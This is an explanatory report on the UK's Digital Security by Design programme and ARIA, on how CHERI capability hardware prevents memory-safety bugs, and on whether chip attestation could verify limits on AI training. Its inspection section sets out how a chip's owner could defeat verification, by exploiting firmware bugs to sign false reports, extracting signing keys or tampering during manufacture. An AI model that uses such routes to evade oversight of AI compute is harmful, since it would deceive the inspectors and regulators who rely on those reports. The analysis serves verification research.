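# Digital Security by Design and ARIA: British government research on secure hardware and its use for verifying AI chips

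## The two British efforts and the problem of trusting a chip's report

The British government has funded research on secure computing through two separate channels, Digital Security by Design and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Digital Security by Design was a programme, now finished, to develop processors that stop a common class of software error from becoming a security hole. ARIA is a permanent agency with a wide scientific remit. Two of its programmes concern machine-checked proofs about critical systems and secure dealings between AI agents, which are AI programs that act on a person's behalf. Both efforts bear on whether outsiders could use reports from AI chips to check that governments or companies are keeping to agreed limits on how they train or use AI models.

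The government announced Digital Security by Design on 28 January 2019 in a press release, *'Designing out' cyber threats to businesses and personal data* (2019), which offered up to £70 million if industry matched the money. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's public research councils, managed the programme. Its partners were Innovate UK, which funds business research, and the research councils for engineering and for social science. UKRI's *Digital security by design* lists the programme as complete and dates it from 2019 to 2025. The core technology was CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a set of processor extensions that the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, had been developing since 2010 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The CHERI team described this history in October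 2019 on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, but dated the programme's announcement to late September. Under the programme, the chip designer Arm built CHERI into a prototype processor and board called Morello.

Parliament created ARIA through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, and the agency was legally established on 25 January 2023. It may do research itself or fund others to do it, in Britain or abroad, through grants, loans, investments or prizes. The Act also allows it to favour research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency within ten years of the Act's passing, but they can give it binding directions on national security grounds. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its programme directors are scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who design and run the programmes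 with considerable autonomy. The report, printed on 15 July 2026, names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as ARIA's sponsor. A week later the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announcing the redistribution of that department's functions and the creation of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. ARIA's website now names the new department as its sponsor.

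### From a software error to a signed report

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells, and finds the data with pointers, which are values that hold a cell's number. In C and C++, in which much low-level software is written, little stops a pointer from reaching cells outside the data it was meant for. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user name and copies in whatever arrives over the network. If a stranger sends 80 bytes, the last 16 overwrite whatever lies next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction the processor will run. A sender who chooses those 16 bytes carefully can take over the program.

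An error of this kind, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, is called a memory-safety bug. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the CHERI team traced the problem to hardware and language designs of the 1970s, which protect memory only in coarse blocks. In UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) on the British programme, the consultancy RSM put memory-safety problems at around 70% of reported vulnerabilities, both when the programme began and when it ended. CHERI replaces plain pointers with capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own bounds and permissions. The processor checks these at every use.

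Such bugs matter most in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or device. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that firmware remains in place when the power is off and that a device may receive few or no updates in its lifetime. An old bug can therefore last as long as the machine. One server contains many separate pieces of firmware. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a hard disk controller, which may have its own small processor and firmware and so need its own protection. The same is true of an AI accelerator, a chip such as a GPU built to train or run AI models. Firmware starts before the operating system and runs beneath it, so an attacker who controls the firmware can hide from security software running above it.

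Secure boot is the usual defence against altered firmware. When the device powers on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and starts it only if the signature is valid under a key the manufacturer has approved. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A related technique, measured boot, records what was loaded by computing a hash of the software at each step, a short number that changes if any byte of the software changes, and storing it where later software cannot rewrite it. Neither technique removes bugs. If the manufacturer signs firmware that contains a memory-safety bug, the firmware passes every check at start-up, and an attacker can exploit the bug once the firmware is running.

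The first program in the chain of checks and the key it relies on have nothing beneath them to check them. They form part of the device's root of trust, the small piece of hardware and code whose correctness the rest of the device's security assumes. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* states that these components must be secure by design because everything else trusts them by default. "Trusted" here means that the rest of the device depends on them, even if they are badly made. NIST's overview page, *Roots of Trust*, adds that a vulnerability in any underlying component could compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it.

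Through a process called attestation, a device with a root of trust can also send a remote party a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded. A common vocabulary for attestation comes from the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An "Attester" produces "Evidence" about itself, a "Verifier" appraises the Evidence against a policy, and a "Relying Party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the Attester. In one of the document's examples, a bank's computers refuse to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

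The Verifier typically first sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The device signs that number and the hashes from its measured boot together, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The Verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with those of software it accepts.

Attestation is often paired with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A hospital that rents a cloud server can ask for an attestation from the TEE, check that the right program is running there, and only then send patient records. TEEs are the closest thing in ordinary commercial use to what an arms inspector would want, because they are meant to shut out even the server's own administrators.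 But an inspector would also have to consider an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory, a much stronger opponent than an administrator working from a keyboard.

### The inspector's problem

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and that each will let the other's inspectors read reports from the AI accelerators in its data centres. An inspector wants to know which programs a given chip ran over the past few months, for how long, and together with how many other chips. But the state under inspection owns the chip and supplies its power and network connection. It also employs skilled engineers, who can take as long as they like to open the chip's package and probe its circuits. A company that reports to a regulator is in much the same position, though its laboratory may be smaller.

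Under an AI agreement, the attacker may be the computer's owner, whereas the owner of a computer that deals with a bank usually wants the computer to be secure, and the attacker is a third party.

Cryptography alone does not make a chip's report trustworthy. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed a message, but not where the key was at the time or whether the message was true. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), which sets out the research area behind one of its programmes, says that encryption and cryptographic signatures made the digital economy possible but do not extend to the physical world. One idea it mentions for physical objects is a "fingerprint" drawn from the tiny imperfections unique to each silicon chip, which would identify the chip and help guard it against tampering. An inspector could use such a fingerprint to confirm that a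 chip is the same one as last year, but not to find out what it computed in between.

For an outsider to believe a chip's report, five conditions must hold.

1. Sound design: the chip as designed must do what its specification promises. This fails if the designers left a flaw, for example one that lets ordinary software read the memory where the signing key sits.
2. Faithful manufacture: the physical chip must match the design. This fails if somebody at the factory or along the supply chain adds, removes or alters a circuit.
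3. Sound firmware: the software that starts the chip and compiles the report must work correctly. This fails if the owner uses a memory-safety bug to take control of approved firmware and have it sign false statements.
4. Protected keys: the private key must stay inside the chip. This fails if the owner extracts the key by physical means, after which any laptop can sign a report in the chip's name.
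5. A report that covers the activity in question: the signed statement must be about the thing the agreement limits. This fails if the report correctly identifies the firmware loaded in January and contains nothing about the training run in March.

The inspector needs all five conditions to hold at once. If the inspector were 90% confident of each, and the five were independent, the confidence that all of them held would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. This figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up, because real failures are not independent. For example, a bug in the firmware may expose the key, and a flaw in the design may make the key easier to extract.

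The conditions also call for different kinds of evidence. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets a written specification, can support the claim that a design or firmware is sound, but it cannot show that a factory followed the design. Checking that requires examining actual chips, and the most thorough examinations tend to destroy them. Confidence in the keys comes largely from skilled people trying and failing to extract them, and it is always provisional because a better-equipped team may later succeed.

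Coverage is a separate problem, because a chip can meet the other four conditions and still be of no use to the inspector. Standard attestation identifies the chip and the software loaded on it, while an AI agreement would concern the computation the chip has performed. Somebody would have to design firmware that records this work and includes the record in the signed report. Even then, the inspector would have records only for the chips they know about.

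### What the programmes were for

Digital Security by Design was a response to ordinary cyber crime. The January 2019 announcement, *'Designing out' cyber threats to businesses and personal data*, promised better protection for businesses and consumers and mentioned hackable home routers and mass leaks of personal data. The programme's three objectives, as RSM recorded them for UKRI, were a more secure hardware platform, more secure services for personal data, and faster adoption of digital technology in industry. The economic case for public funding was that hardware makers would not build a new kind of processor without software to run on it, developers would not write software for a processor that did not exist, and customers did not know enough about the risk to demand either.

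Digital Security by Design is meant to protect a machine's owner from outside attackers. UKRI says Morello makes it harder to attack technology infrastructure and "remotely take control". One of the programme's academic projects, CAPcelerate, studied how capabilities could protect systems that contain accelerators, including AI accelerators. That work is closer to AI chips, but protecting such a system's memory is a separate task from convincing a foreign inspector of what the system computed.

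ARIA's programmes come somewhat closer to verifying AI chips, though they have different aims. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes an effort to have AI agents model and verify critical systems, with a focus since May 2026 on cyber security. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is about AI agents that coordinate securely for the people they represent, and its planned work includes roots of trust anchored in the physical world. Two details hint at a wider interest, though neither amounts to a programme objective. The reading list in *Trust Everything, Everywhere* includes a paper by Glaser and colleagues on verifying nuclear warheads, and Nora Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI, has worked on hardware guarantees and on safety claims between parties that do not trust each other.

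It is therefore an inference that any of this work could be used to verify an AI agreement, and that inference has to be tested one condition at a time, taking into account the attacker and the chip in the original research. If a small CHERI processor withstands malicious messages from the internet, that is good evidence about its firmware, but no evidence that a large AI accelerator's signing key would be safe from an owner who has opened the chip's package.

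## How CHERI hardware checks every memory access

CHERI extends an instruction set architecture, the specification of what a processor's instructions do. Its main addition is the capability, which replaces a plain pointer. The founding project, at Cambridge and SRI International, ran until September 2019 (Neumann, Watson and Moore, 2020, *Crash-Worthy Trustworthy Systems R&D (CTSRD)*). The researchers began with the MIPS instruction set and later adapted the design to Arm's instruction set and to RISC-V, an open one. Watson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) published version 9 of the specification as *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions*.

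Capabilities are older than CHERI. Early machines such as the CAP computer and Intel's iAPX 432 kept the bounds of each object in a separate table. *CHERI Concentrate* (Woodruff, Joannou and colleagues, 2019) points out that a processor avoids an extra memory access if the pointer itself holds the bounds.

### The parts of a capability

If the 64-byte buffer for a user name starts at address 0x1000, it runs to 0x103F, and the next byte, at 0x1040, belongs to something else. The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, in which 0x40 is 64. On an ordinary 64-bit processor, the program's pointer to the buffer is just the number 0x1000, whereas on a 64-bit CHERI processor it is a 128-bit capability plus one extra bit, the validity tag.

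| Field | Size | Value for the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | 0x1000 |
| Bounds | 27 bits, compressed | From 0x1000 up to, but not including, 0x1040 |
| Permissions | 16 bits | Load and store data; no execution |
| Object type | 18 bits | −1, meaning "not sealed" |
| Validity tag | 1 bit, held separately | 1, meaning "valid" |

These field sizes come from a set of technical notes titled *Cheri Concentrate* and add up to 125 of the 128 bits. Morello uses the same kinds of field but compresses the bounds slightly differently.

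An ordinary pointer has only the address. The bounds define which memory the capability can reach, and the permissions limit what a program can do there. A capability for data normally lacks permission to execute, so an attacker who fills the buffer with machine code cannot use that capability to run it. The object type is used for sealing, which locks a capability against use.

The tag records whether the other 128 bits are a genuine capability or ordinary data. According to CTSRD-CHERI's online documentation, *CHERI capabilities*, the tag is stored outside addressable memory, so it has no address that a program could write to. Arm's Morello has one tag for every 16 bytes of memory, the size of one capability. When the processor loads a capability into a register, it loads the tag too.

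Ordinary memory chips have no room for these extra bits. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) describes prototypes that keep the tags in a table in a protected part of memory. The table needs one bit for every 128, or about 0.8% of memory. It has several levels, and an upper level records whether a whole region contains any capabilities. Video and image data contain none, so the hardware can usually skip the detailed lookup for them.

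### The check at each access

Every load, store and instruction fetch needs a capability that authorises it. Watson and colleagues print the formal definition of a load instruction for the MIPS version of CHERI. Before the processor reads *n* bytes at address *a*, it makes these checks in order:

1. The capability's tag is 1.
2. The capability is not sealed.
3. Its permissions include loading.
4. The access ends within the upper bound: *a* + *n* ≤ top.
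5. The access starts within the lower bound: *a* ≥ base.
6. The address is a suitable multiple for data of that size.

The processor translates the address and fetches the data only after every check passes. If a check fails, the processor raises an exception, which stops the program at that instruction and passes control to the operating system. A store goes through equivalent checks but requires permission to store instead of permission to load.

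When the stranger's 80 bytes arrive and the program copies them one at a time, the first 64 fit. Writing the next byte at 0x1040 would require an upper bound of at least 0x1041, but the upper bound is 0x1040, so the processor raises an exception and the neighbouring byte keeps its old value. The program still has a bug, and the stranger has probably crashed it, but the overflow has not given them control of it.

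The limit also holds when the operating system does the copying. If the program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to put 80 bytes into the buffer, the kernel can make the copy through the capability that the program supplied. The same upper bound then applies, even though the kernel has other capabilities that cover all of memory. This prevents a "confused deputy" error, in which a privileged program misuses its powers on behalf of a less privileged one.

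### How the bounds fit into 27 bits

An early CHERI format stored the base, length and current address as three separate 64-bit numbers, and each capability took up 256 bits. Woodruff and colleagues halved that size by taking advantage of the fact that the three values usually share most of their leading digits. Their method resembles scientific notation, which writes a number as a mantissa (its significant digits) and an exponent (its scale).

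In the 128-bit format, the base and the top each have a 14-bit mantissa, *B* and *T*, and they share an exponent *E*. The processor takes the missing leading digits from the current address. Let *A* be the current address divided by 2^(*E*+14), rounded down. Then:

base = (*A* + *c*_b) × 2^(*E*+14) + *B* × 2^*E*

top = (*A* + *c*_t) × 2^(*E*+14) + *T* × 2^*E*

The corrections *c*_b and *c*_t, each −1, 0 or 1, are needed when the current address and the bound lie on opposite sides of a multiple of 2^(*E*+14). For the example buffer, *E* and *A* are both 0, *B* is 0x1000 and *T* is 0x1040, so the bounds are exact. The capability stores only the lower 12 bits of *T*, because the processor can compute the top two from *B* and the length.

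The corrections matter because C programs often move a pointer outside its object and bring it back before using it. Woodruff and colleagues found an example in zlib, a widely used compression library, which moves a pointer 257 places below the start of a table and then adds an offset larger than 257. When they invalidated every pointer that left its object, several programs stopped working. CHERI therefore allows a pointer to leave its object and checks the bounds only when the program uses the pointer.

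The processor can reconstruct the bounds only while the address stays within a certain range. For the example buffer, that range is 16 KiB, from about 0x0800 to 0x4800. If the program moves the pointer to 0x4010, *A* becomes 1, the processor applies a correction of −1 to each bound, and it still calculates the base as 0x1000. If the program moves the pointer well beyond the range, the processor clears the tag, and moving the pointer back does not restore the tag.

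Objects smaller than 4,096 bytes can have exact bounds. For larger ones, the format must also store the exponent *E*, which takes up the lowest three bits of each mantissa. The bounds are then exact only if both ends of the object lie on multiples of 2^(*E*+3) bytes. *E* goes up by one each time the length doubles, so the required multiple is 2,048 bytes for a one-mebibyte object and 2 MiB for a one-gibibyte object. An object one byte longer than a mebibyte gets bounds that cover 2,047 bytes after its end.

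If another object sat in those extra bytes, the capability would give access to it too. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Bounds imprecision, sub-object bounds, and custom allocators*, the compiler, the linker and the run-time environment are responsible for preventing this, generally by adding padding and alignment. The danger is greater in programs that manage their own memory, since their programmers may not know about this requirement. CHERI provides a version of the bounds-setting instruction that raises an exception if the requested bounds cannot be exact. In practice, the padding may add little overhead. Woodruff and colleagues never saw FreeBSD's standard memory allocator need more than six bits of precision, because it already aligns its allocations.

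### Where valid capabilities come from

Two rules govern how a program can create capabilities. The first, provenance validity, requires a valid capability to come from another valid capability, through an instruction meant for that purpose. The second, monotonicity, prevents the new capability from having wider bounds or more permissions than its source. Arm (2021) combines these rules by defining a derived capability as a copy with some permissions optionally removed and the bounds optionally narrowed.

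The program has saved its capability for the buffer in memory at 0x2000. An attacker tries to forge a pointer by exploiting a bug in code that is allowed to write there, replacing the eight bytes that hold the address with an address the attacker has chosen. Because this is an ordinary data write, the hardware clears the tag for that 16-byte slot. It raises no exception yet, since programs often overwrite old pointers when they reuse memory. When the program later loads the altered capability and tries to use it, the tag is 0 and the first check fails. Writing back exactly the same bytes would not help the attacker, because any ordinary write clears the tag. The attacker also cannot send a working capability over the network, since bytes from the network arrive without tags.

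Legitimate copying still works. The standard C copying routine uses special instructions that move a capability and its tag together.

Under the monotonicity rule, a program can narrow a capability's bounds but not widen them. Suppose the family name occupies 16 bytes of the buffer, from 0x1010 to 0x101F, and the program calls a routine that should change only that field. The program derives a capability with bounds from 0x1010 to 0x1020 and passes it to the routine. A write to 0x1020 now fails, although that byte is still inside the buffer. If the routine tries to widen its capability to the original 64 bytes, the MIPS version of CHERI raises an exception, while the Arm version returns a result with its tag cleared. Either way, the routine has no valid pointer to the rest of the buffer. The calling program keeps its original capability and can still use all 64 bytes.

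When the machine powers on, the hardware clears all the tags in memory and gives the firmware the first capabilities, which cover the whole address space. The firmware derives narrower ones for the boot loader, which does the same for the operating system, and so on up to applications. Early firmware therefore has authority over all of memory, and CHERI limits the damage from a bug there only as far as its developers narrow the capabilities it uses.

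The memory allocator normally sets the bounds for a block that a program requests, and the compiler sets them for a function's local variables. The hardware enforces whatever bounds it receives, so if a faulty allocator set the bounds for the user name at 640 bytes instead of 64, the write to 0x1040 would pass every check.

### Sealing and compartments

A program sometimes needs to give another piece of code a pointer that the recipient can keep and hand back but not use. CHERI supports this by sealing the capability, which changes its object type from −1 to another value. The processor then blocks reads and writes through the capability, and any attempt to alter it fails. For example, the program could seal its capability for the buffer at 0x1000 and give it to a plug-in. The plug-in can return it later, but only code with authority over that object type can unseal it.

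Sealing also lets programmers divide a program into compartments, each of which can reach only the memory and functions it has been given. Running code can reach only the memory covered by the capabilities in its registers, along with anything covered by further capabilities stored in that memory. A compartment that parses incoming messages could hold the 16-byte capability for the family name but no capability leading to the program's encryption keys. An attacker who took full control of the parser would still be able to reach only what the parser could.

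When one compartment calls another, the called code needs access to memory that the caller cannot touch. Watson and colleagues describe an instruction, CCall, that provides this access using a pair of sealed capabilities, one for code and one for data. The processor checks that both have the same object type, unseals them, and jumps to the code in a single step. The caller cannot alter the sealed code capability, so it cannot choose a different starting point in the called code. A simpler variant, called a sentry, is a sealed capability for an entry point alone.

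Web browsers and phone apps already confine risky code by running it in separate processes, each with its own address space. But processes can share memory only in whole pages, typically 4,096 bytes or more, and the overhead grows with the number of processes and how much they communicate. CHERI compartments can run in the same address space and share as little as a single field of a record.

Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, built a working compartment system on Morello. Each compartment has one capability that limits the code it can run and another that limits the data it can access. A small privileged program, the switcher, stores these pairs where no compartment can read them. To call another compartment, the caller jumps to the switcher through a sealed capability. The switcher then changes the stack and installs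 the other compartment's pair before the called function starts. A compartment cannot install a pair that gives it more access.

The isolation depends on software as well as the processor. Kressel and colleagues list the switcher, early boot code, memory manager, scheduler and interrupt handler among the parts that must be trusted. A flaw in any of these could give a compartment access to memory it should not have.

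### Why freed memory needs a separate step

Bounds and tags do not record whether an object still exists. Suppose the program finishes with the user name and calls free(), the C function that releases memory, but a copy of the capability remains. If the allocator then reuses the same 64 bytes for a password, the old capability still has a tag of 1 and bounds from 0x1000 to 0x1040, so a read through it passes all the checks and returns the password. This is a use-after-free bug. Protection against such errors is called temporal safety, as distinct from the spatial safety that bounds provide.

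One remedy is to revoke every copy of a capability when its object is freed. CHERI keeps no list of these copies, so revocation requires an exhaustive search of memory and registers, according to *PICASSO* (2026), which proposes a different way of handling freed memory. Searching after every call to free() would be far too slow. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for capabilities to many freed objects at once.

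When the program frees the buffer, the allocator puts its 64 bytes in quarantine and does not reuse them. It also marks the buffer in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory, setting the bits for 0x1000, 0x1010, 0x1020 and 0x1030. Once enough memory is in quarantine, the kernel sweeps the registers and every page of memory that may hold capabilities. For each capability it finds, it looks up the bit for the capability's lower bound and, if that bit is set, clears the capability's tag.

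The sweep uses the lower bound because a pointer's current address may have moved outside the object. It finds both the original capability, whose lower bound is 0x1000, and the narrowed one for the family name, whose lower bound is 0x1010. The search is exact because tags distinguish capabilities from other data. On an ordinary processor, the kernel could not be sure whether the number 0x1000 in memory was a pointer or a quantity.

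The program can keep running during most of this work, so it might copy an old capability from a page that the kernel has not yet searched into one it has already searched. Morello prevents this with a load barrier. If the program tries to load a capability from an unsearched page, the processor interrupts it and the kernel searches that page first, so the program never obtains a capability that the current sweep should have revoked.

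Memory freed during a sweep cannot be reused until the next one finishes, because the kernel may already have passed over a pointer to it. The kernel increases a shared counter at the start and end of each sweep. Before reusing a freed block, the allocator waits for two increases if the counter was even when the block was freed, meaning that no sweep was running, or three if it was odd.

Whether a CHERI machine has temporal safety depends on its operating system and allocator, because the basic processor checks do not provide it. CheriBSD's *Heap temporal memory safety* describes revocation, which adds this protection, as part of version 23.11 of CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted for CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, states that CHERI does not provide temporal safety and that there are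 no plans to add it, which is correct for the basic processor checks but not for CheriBSD with revocation.

Even with revocation, an old capability may keep working between the call to free() and the end of the sweep. Filardo and colleagues consider this tolerable because the memory has not yet been reused and the old pointer can reach only the old object. This stops an attacker from reading or overwriting a new object, but the attacker may still be able to read a secret left in the old one. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) notes that the allocator can deal with this by filling the memory with zeros as soon as the program frees it.

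Wang and colleagues also propose blocking access to memory as soon as it is freed. Their design fills the freed memory with poison capabilities, which make the processor reject ordinary access to the memory containing them. The design works even for programs that request one large block and divide it up themselves, such as the PostgreSQL database and the Apache web server. When such a program frees a small piece internally, the system allocator is not notified, so the usual sweep does not invalidate pointers to that piece.

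Another gap is in the stack, the area of memory that holds running functions' local variables. When a function returns, the next function reuses its part of the stack without a call to free(). If the user-name buffer was a local variable and a pointer to it survives elsewhere, that pointer can reach the next function's data. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a function's stack pointer an identification number, or "colour", when the function starts. Every capability derived from that pointer carries the same colour. When the function returns, the software marks the colour as invalid, and the processor rejects further use of those capabilities. To save colours, the compiler skips functions whose pointers cannot outlive them.

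*PoisonCap* leaves stack protection for future work. *FRESCO* protects both the stack and the heap, the memory that programs request and free explicitly, but it does not generally prevent programs from reading uninitialised memory. Both teams tested their designs on emulators and reprogrammable chips, but Morello includes neither design.

### Pure-capability and hybrid code

The protection also depends on how the software was compiled. In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including pointers the programmer never sees, such as the return address that tells the processor where to continue when a function ends. To overwrite a return address, an attacker would first have to get past the bounds of some buffer, and even then the address would lose its tag, so the jump would fail.

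Existing C and C++ programs usually need to be recompiled for this, with some changes to the source. Pointers double in size, which changes the layout of data in memory. Code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer variable keeps the address but loses the tag and the bounds, so programmers have to use a type that can hold a whole capability.

In hybrid code, pointers are ordinary integers unless the programmer marks them as capabilities. The processor checks unmarked pointers against a single default data capability, which may cover all of the program's memory. If it does, and the pointer to the buffer is the ordinary integer 0x1000, a write past the buffer's end to 0x1040 succeeds. A program running on a CHERI processor can therefore still have the overflow that CHERI was designed to stop.

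Hybrid code is useful for putting older software into compartments. Kressel and colleagues did this on Morello by narrowing the default data capability to each compartment's own memory, so an overflow can damage data inside the compartment but cannot spread beyond it. They tried two ways of sharing data between compartments. In the first, the programmer rewrites individual pointers as capabilities, which gives tight bounds but takes a lot of work for large compartments. In the second, two compartments have overlapping memory ranges. The programmer only has to label the shared data, but both compartments can access all of it at any time, and three compartments cannot share the same region because each range must be contiguous.

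Filardo and colleagues advise against mixing the two kinds of pointer, which they say is rarely worth the effort. Watson and colleagues reserve hybrid code mainly for special purposes, such as boot loaders and the early stages of starting a kernel. Anyone assessing a device's firmware would therefore need to know which parts are pure-capability code, because a CHERI processor can also run hybrid code.

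### Errors that CHERI does not address

CHERI does not prevent mistakes within a capability's bounds. If the program uses its full 64-byte capability to write the first 16 bytes of the user name and continues past them, it will overwrite the family name at 0x1010 without raising an exception. A capability narrowed to the first field would stop this, but the compiler or programmer has to create it.

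The processor also cannot check whether a permitted action is sensible. A program can accept the wrong password, or sign a false statement with a key it is entitled to use, without ever making an invalid memory access. Compartments can limit which code has access to the key, but they do not ensure that this code is correct.

Uninitialised memory is another risk. If an allocator hands out a block without clearing it, the new owner can read what the previous owner left there. On a CHERI machine, that data may include valid capabilities, which would let the new owner reach memory it shouldn't have access to. Wang and colleagues note that some research allocators for CHERI had this weakness, presumably because clearing memory takes time.

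Poor configuration can also weaken the protection. Faily analysed reports from 15 teams that moved defence-related software to Morello, and listed unsafe default settings and unstable development tools among the ways CHERI might give attackers new opportunities.

The guarantees cover the results of instructions, but not everything an observer could learn from a chip. Gülmez and colleagues exclude side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing, and attacks on transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions speculatively and later discards the results. They say this is consistent with earlier CHERI work on processors of this class. The CHERI specification's threat model excludes physical interference. Using an emulator, Schreyer (2026) showed in *CHERI under Fault Injection* that one or two precisely placed hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a capability's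 bounds, could defeat the checks.

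## What Digital Security by Design built, spent and achieved

In 2018, UKRI asked British companies which of their problems a new public fund could help solve. Goodacre's end-of-programme slides, *Digital Security by Design Challenge*, report that the companies said a market failure was stopping industry from introducing technology that could block attacks on vulnerable software.

Hardware makers and software developers were deadlocked, each waiting for the other to go first. A phone maker that added CHERI to its processor, for example, would have to pay for the design and give up space on the chip, but no app would use the new protection when the phone went on sale. In its final evaluation for UKRI, RSM concluded that no single company had a commercial motive to solve the problem, so companies kept patching vulnerabilities as they found them.

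The programme paid for a prototype chip and for software to run on it over the same few years. Goodacre, who directed the programme, said it aimed to have a new hardware approach "proven in at least two major industrial markets" by 2025. The approach was also meant to protect against at least half of known vulnerabilities.

### Where the money went

RSM lists these strands of work:

| Work | Dates | Public funding | Recipients |
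|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype processor and board | Oct 2019 – Oct 2024 | £37.5 million | Arm, with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh |
| Academic research | Jul 2020 – May 2025 | £9.6 million | Nine projects |
| Software and development tools | Apr 2021 – Dec 2024 | £8.2 million | Ten small-company projects, then ten larger ones |
| Social science | Sep 2020 – Aug 2024 | £3.6 million | Discribe Hub+, run by four universities |
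| First industrial demonstrator | Jan 2021 – Jan 2025 | £5.8 million | The Hut Group, an online retailer |
| Further demonstrators | Mar 2022 – Mar 2025 | £6 million | Five projects |
| Technology Access Programme | Aug 2021 – Mar 2025 | £1.8 million | Digital Catapult, which supported 51 businesses |
| Sunburst | Sep 2023 – Dec 2024 | Amount not given | lowRISC, a maker of open chip designs |

Without Sunburst, the amounts add up to £72.5 million, and slightly more than half of that went to the Arm project.

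The academic projects mostly studied what software could do with capabilities. One, CHaOS, developed ways for operating systems to divide software into compartments. Its leader reported in 2023 that these methods had become standard on Morello. Another, CAP-TEE, worked on trusted execution environments and came across a vulnerability that the server maker Supermicro then patched. The social scientists at Discribe studied why companies do or do not adopt secure hardware, and whether software engineers were ready to work with it.

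The demonstrators were business projects that tried the technology on practical problems. They covered online retail, gas networks, cars, general computing infrastructure and edge computing (processing data close to where it is collected). Thales led a second car project, on a braking system. People from two demonstrators told RSM that CHERI had exposed previously unnoticed memory errors. Someone from another said their existing engineering processes and standards did not fit the new technology.

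The Technology Access Programme gave businesses expert help and let them experiment with a board for a few months. The first five groups used Morello, and the sixth, of seven companies, used the smaller Sonata board. Average scores for how easy CHERI was to use on Morello rose from 6.9 out of 10 in the first group to 8.2 in the third. But the third group had only four members, and RSM attributes the rise partly to Digital Catapult choosing participants more strictly. In the second group, six of the 14 members found some of the technology less developed than they had expected.

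The pandemic delayed the whole programme by nine months. A component shortage then threatened the supply of Morello boards, which most of the other projects needed. RSM considered this a serious risk in 2022, but Arm eventually delivered the boards.

### The three boards

Morello is the largest of the programme's three boards and the only one with a CHERI processor made as a physical chip. The chip is made on a 7-nanometre process and has four 64-bit cores, which are based on Arm's Neoverse N1 server processor and designed to run at about 2.5 GHz. Morello is in the same class as the processors in phones, laptops and servers, so researchers could run full operating systems on it and measure the results on realistic hardware. But it was expensive to make. Arm distributed the boards to research and industrial partners and never turned Morello into a commercial product.

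The other two boards came from Sunburst, a project the programme had not originally planned. In September 2022, Microsoft announced CHERIoT, its adaptation of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small processors that run devices such as sensors, door locks and industrial controls. The programme then paid lowRISC to build test boards around CHERIoT-Ibex, a version of lowRISC's 32-bit Ibex processor with CHERIoT added.

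Sonata is the cheaper of the two, and anyone could buy one for around £340 in 2025. Engineers load the CHERIoT-Ibex design onto its field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. RISC-V International's *The Sonata* describes a system meant to feel like an ordinary microcontroller, with the usual connections for sensors and USB devices. Sonata's design is open source, from the circuit board to the software, so engineers can also run it on a similar FPGA board. Symphony has more features and lets engineers study how CHERI works as part of a larger system.

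An FPGA is convenient for testing software, but it is slower than a purpose-made chip and uses more power, so a manufacturer would not normally put one in a cheap mass-produced device. Sonata and Symphony allowed companies to start writing programs for CHERI microcontrollers before any such chips were on sale.

### Targets and results

RSM's final evaluation is dated 4 July 2025, shortly after the last funded project was due to end.

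| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money from other government bodies | £6 million by 2025 | £30 million |
| Private co-investment | £117 million by 2025 | Just over £238 million |
| Private research spending on CHERI products and services | £800 million by 2027 | £238 million, with a further £190 million forecast |
| Companies giving the board a positive evaluation | 200 by 2025 | Probably not met |
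| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 PhDs and MPhils | 23 PhDs and 31 master's degrees, some unfinished |
| Industrial demonstrators | Up to 5 | 6 |
| Academic publications | None given | 209 |
| CHERI products on sale | No number given | None |

Some of these successes are less clear than they look. The target for degrees covered only research degrees (PhDs and MPhils), but the result includes master's degrees of any kind. The programme had 23 PhDs. The figure for jobs comes from UKRI's own records. RSM thinks it is probably too low, because it leaves out companies that developed CHERI products independently, but says it is unclear how many of the jobs would have existed anyway.

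The target for company evaluations was meant to show how many businesses might later use CHERI in their products. RSM reports that 80% of survey respondents viewed Morello favourably for this purpose, but the survey, which Innovate UK ran in December 2022 and January 2023, had only 14 respondents, six of them businesses. RSM concluded that the programme was unlikely to have met the target, since fewer than 200 businesses had taken part in it. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is consistent with this, as it counted 136 companies in the core group with experience of CHERI.

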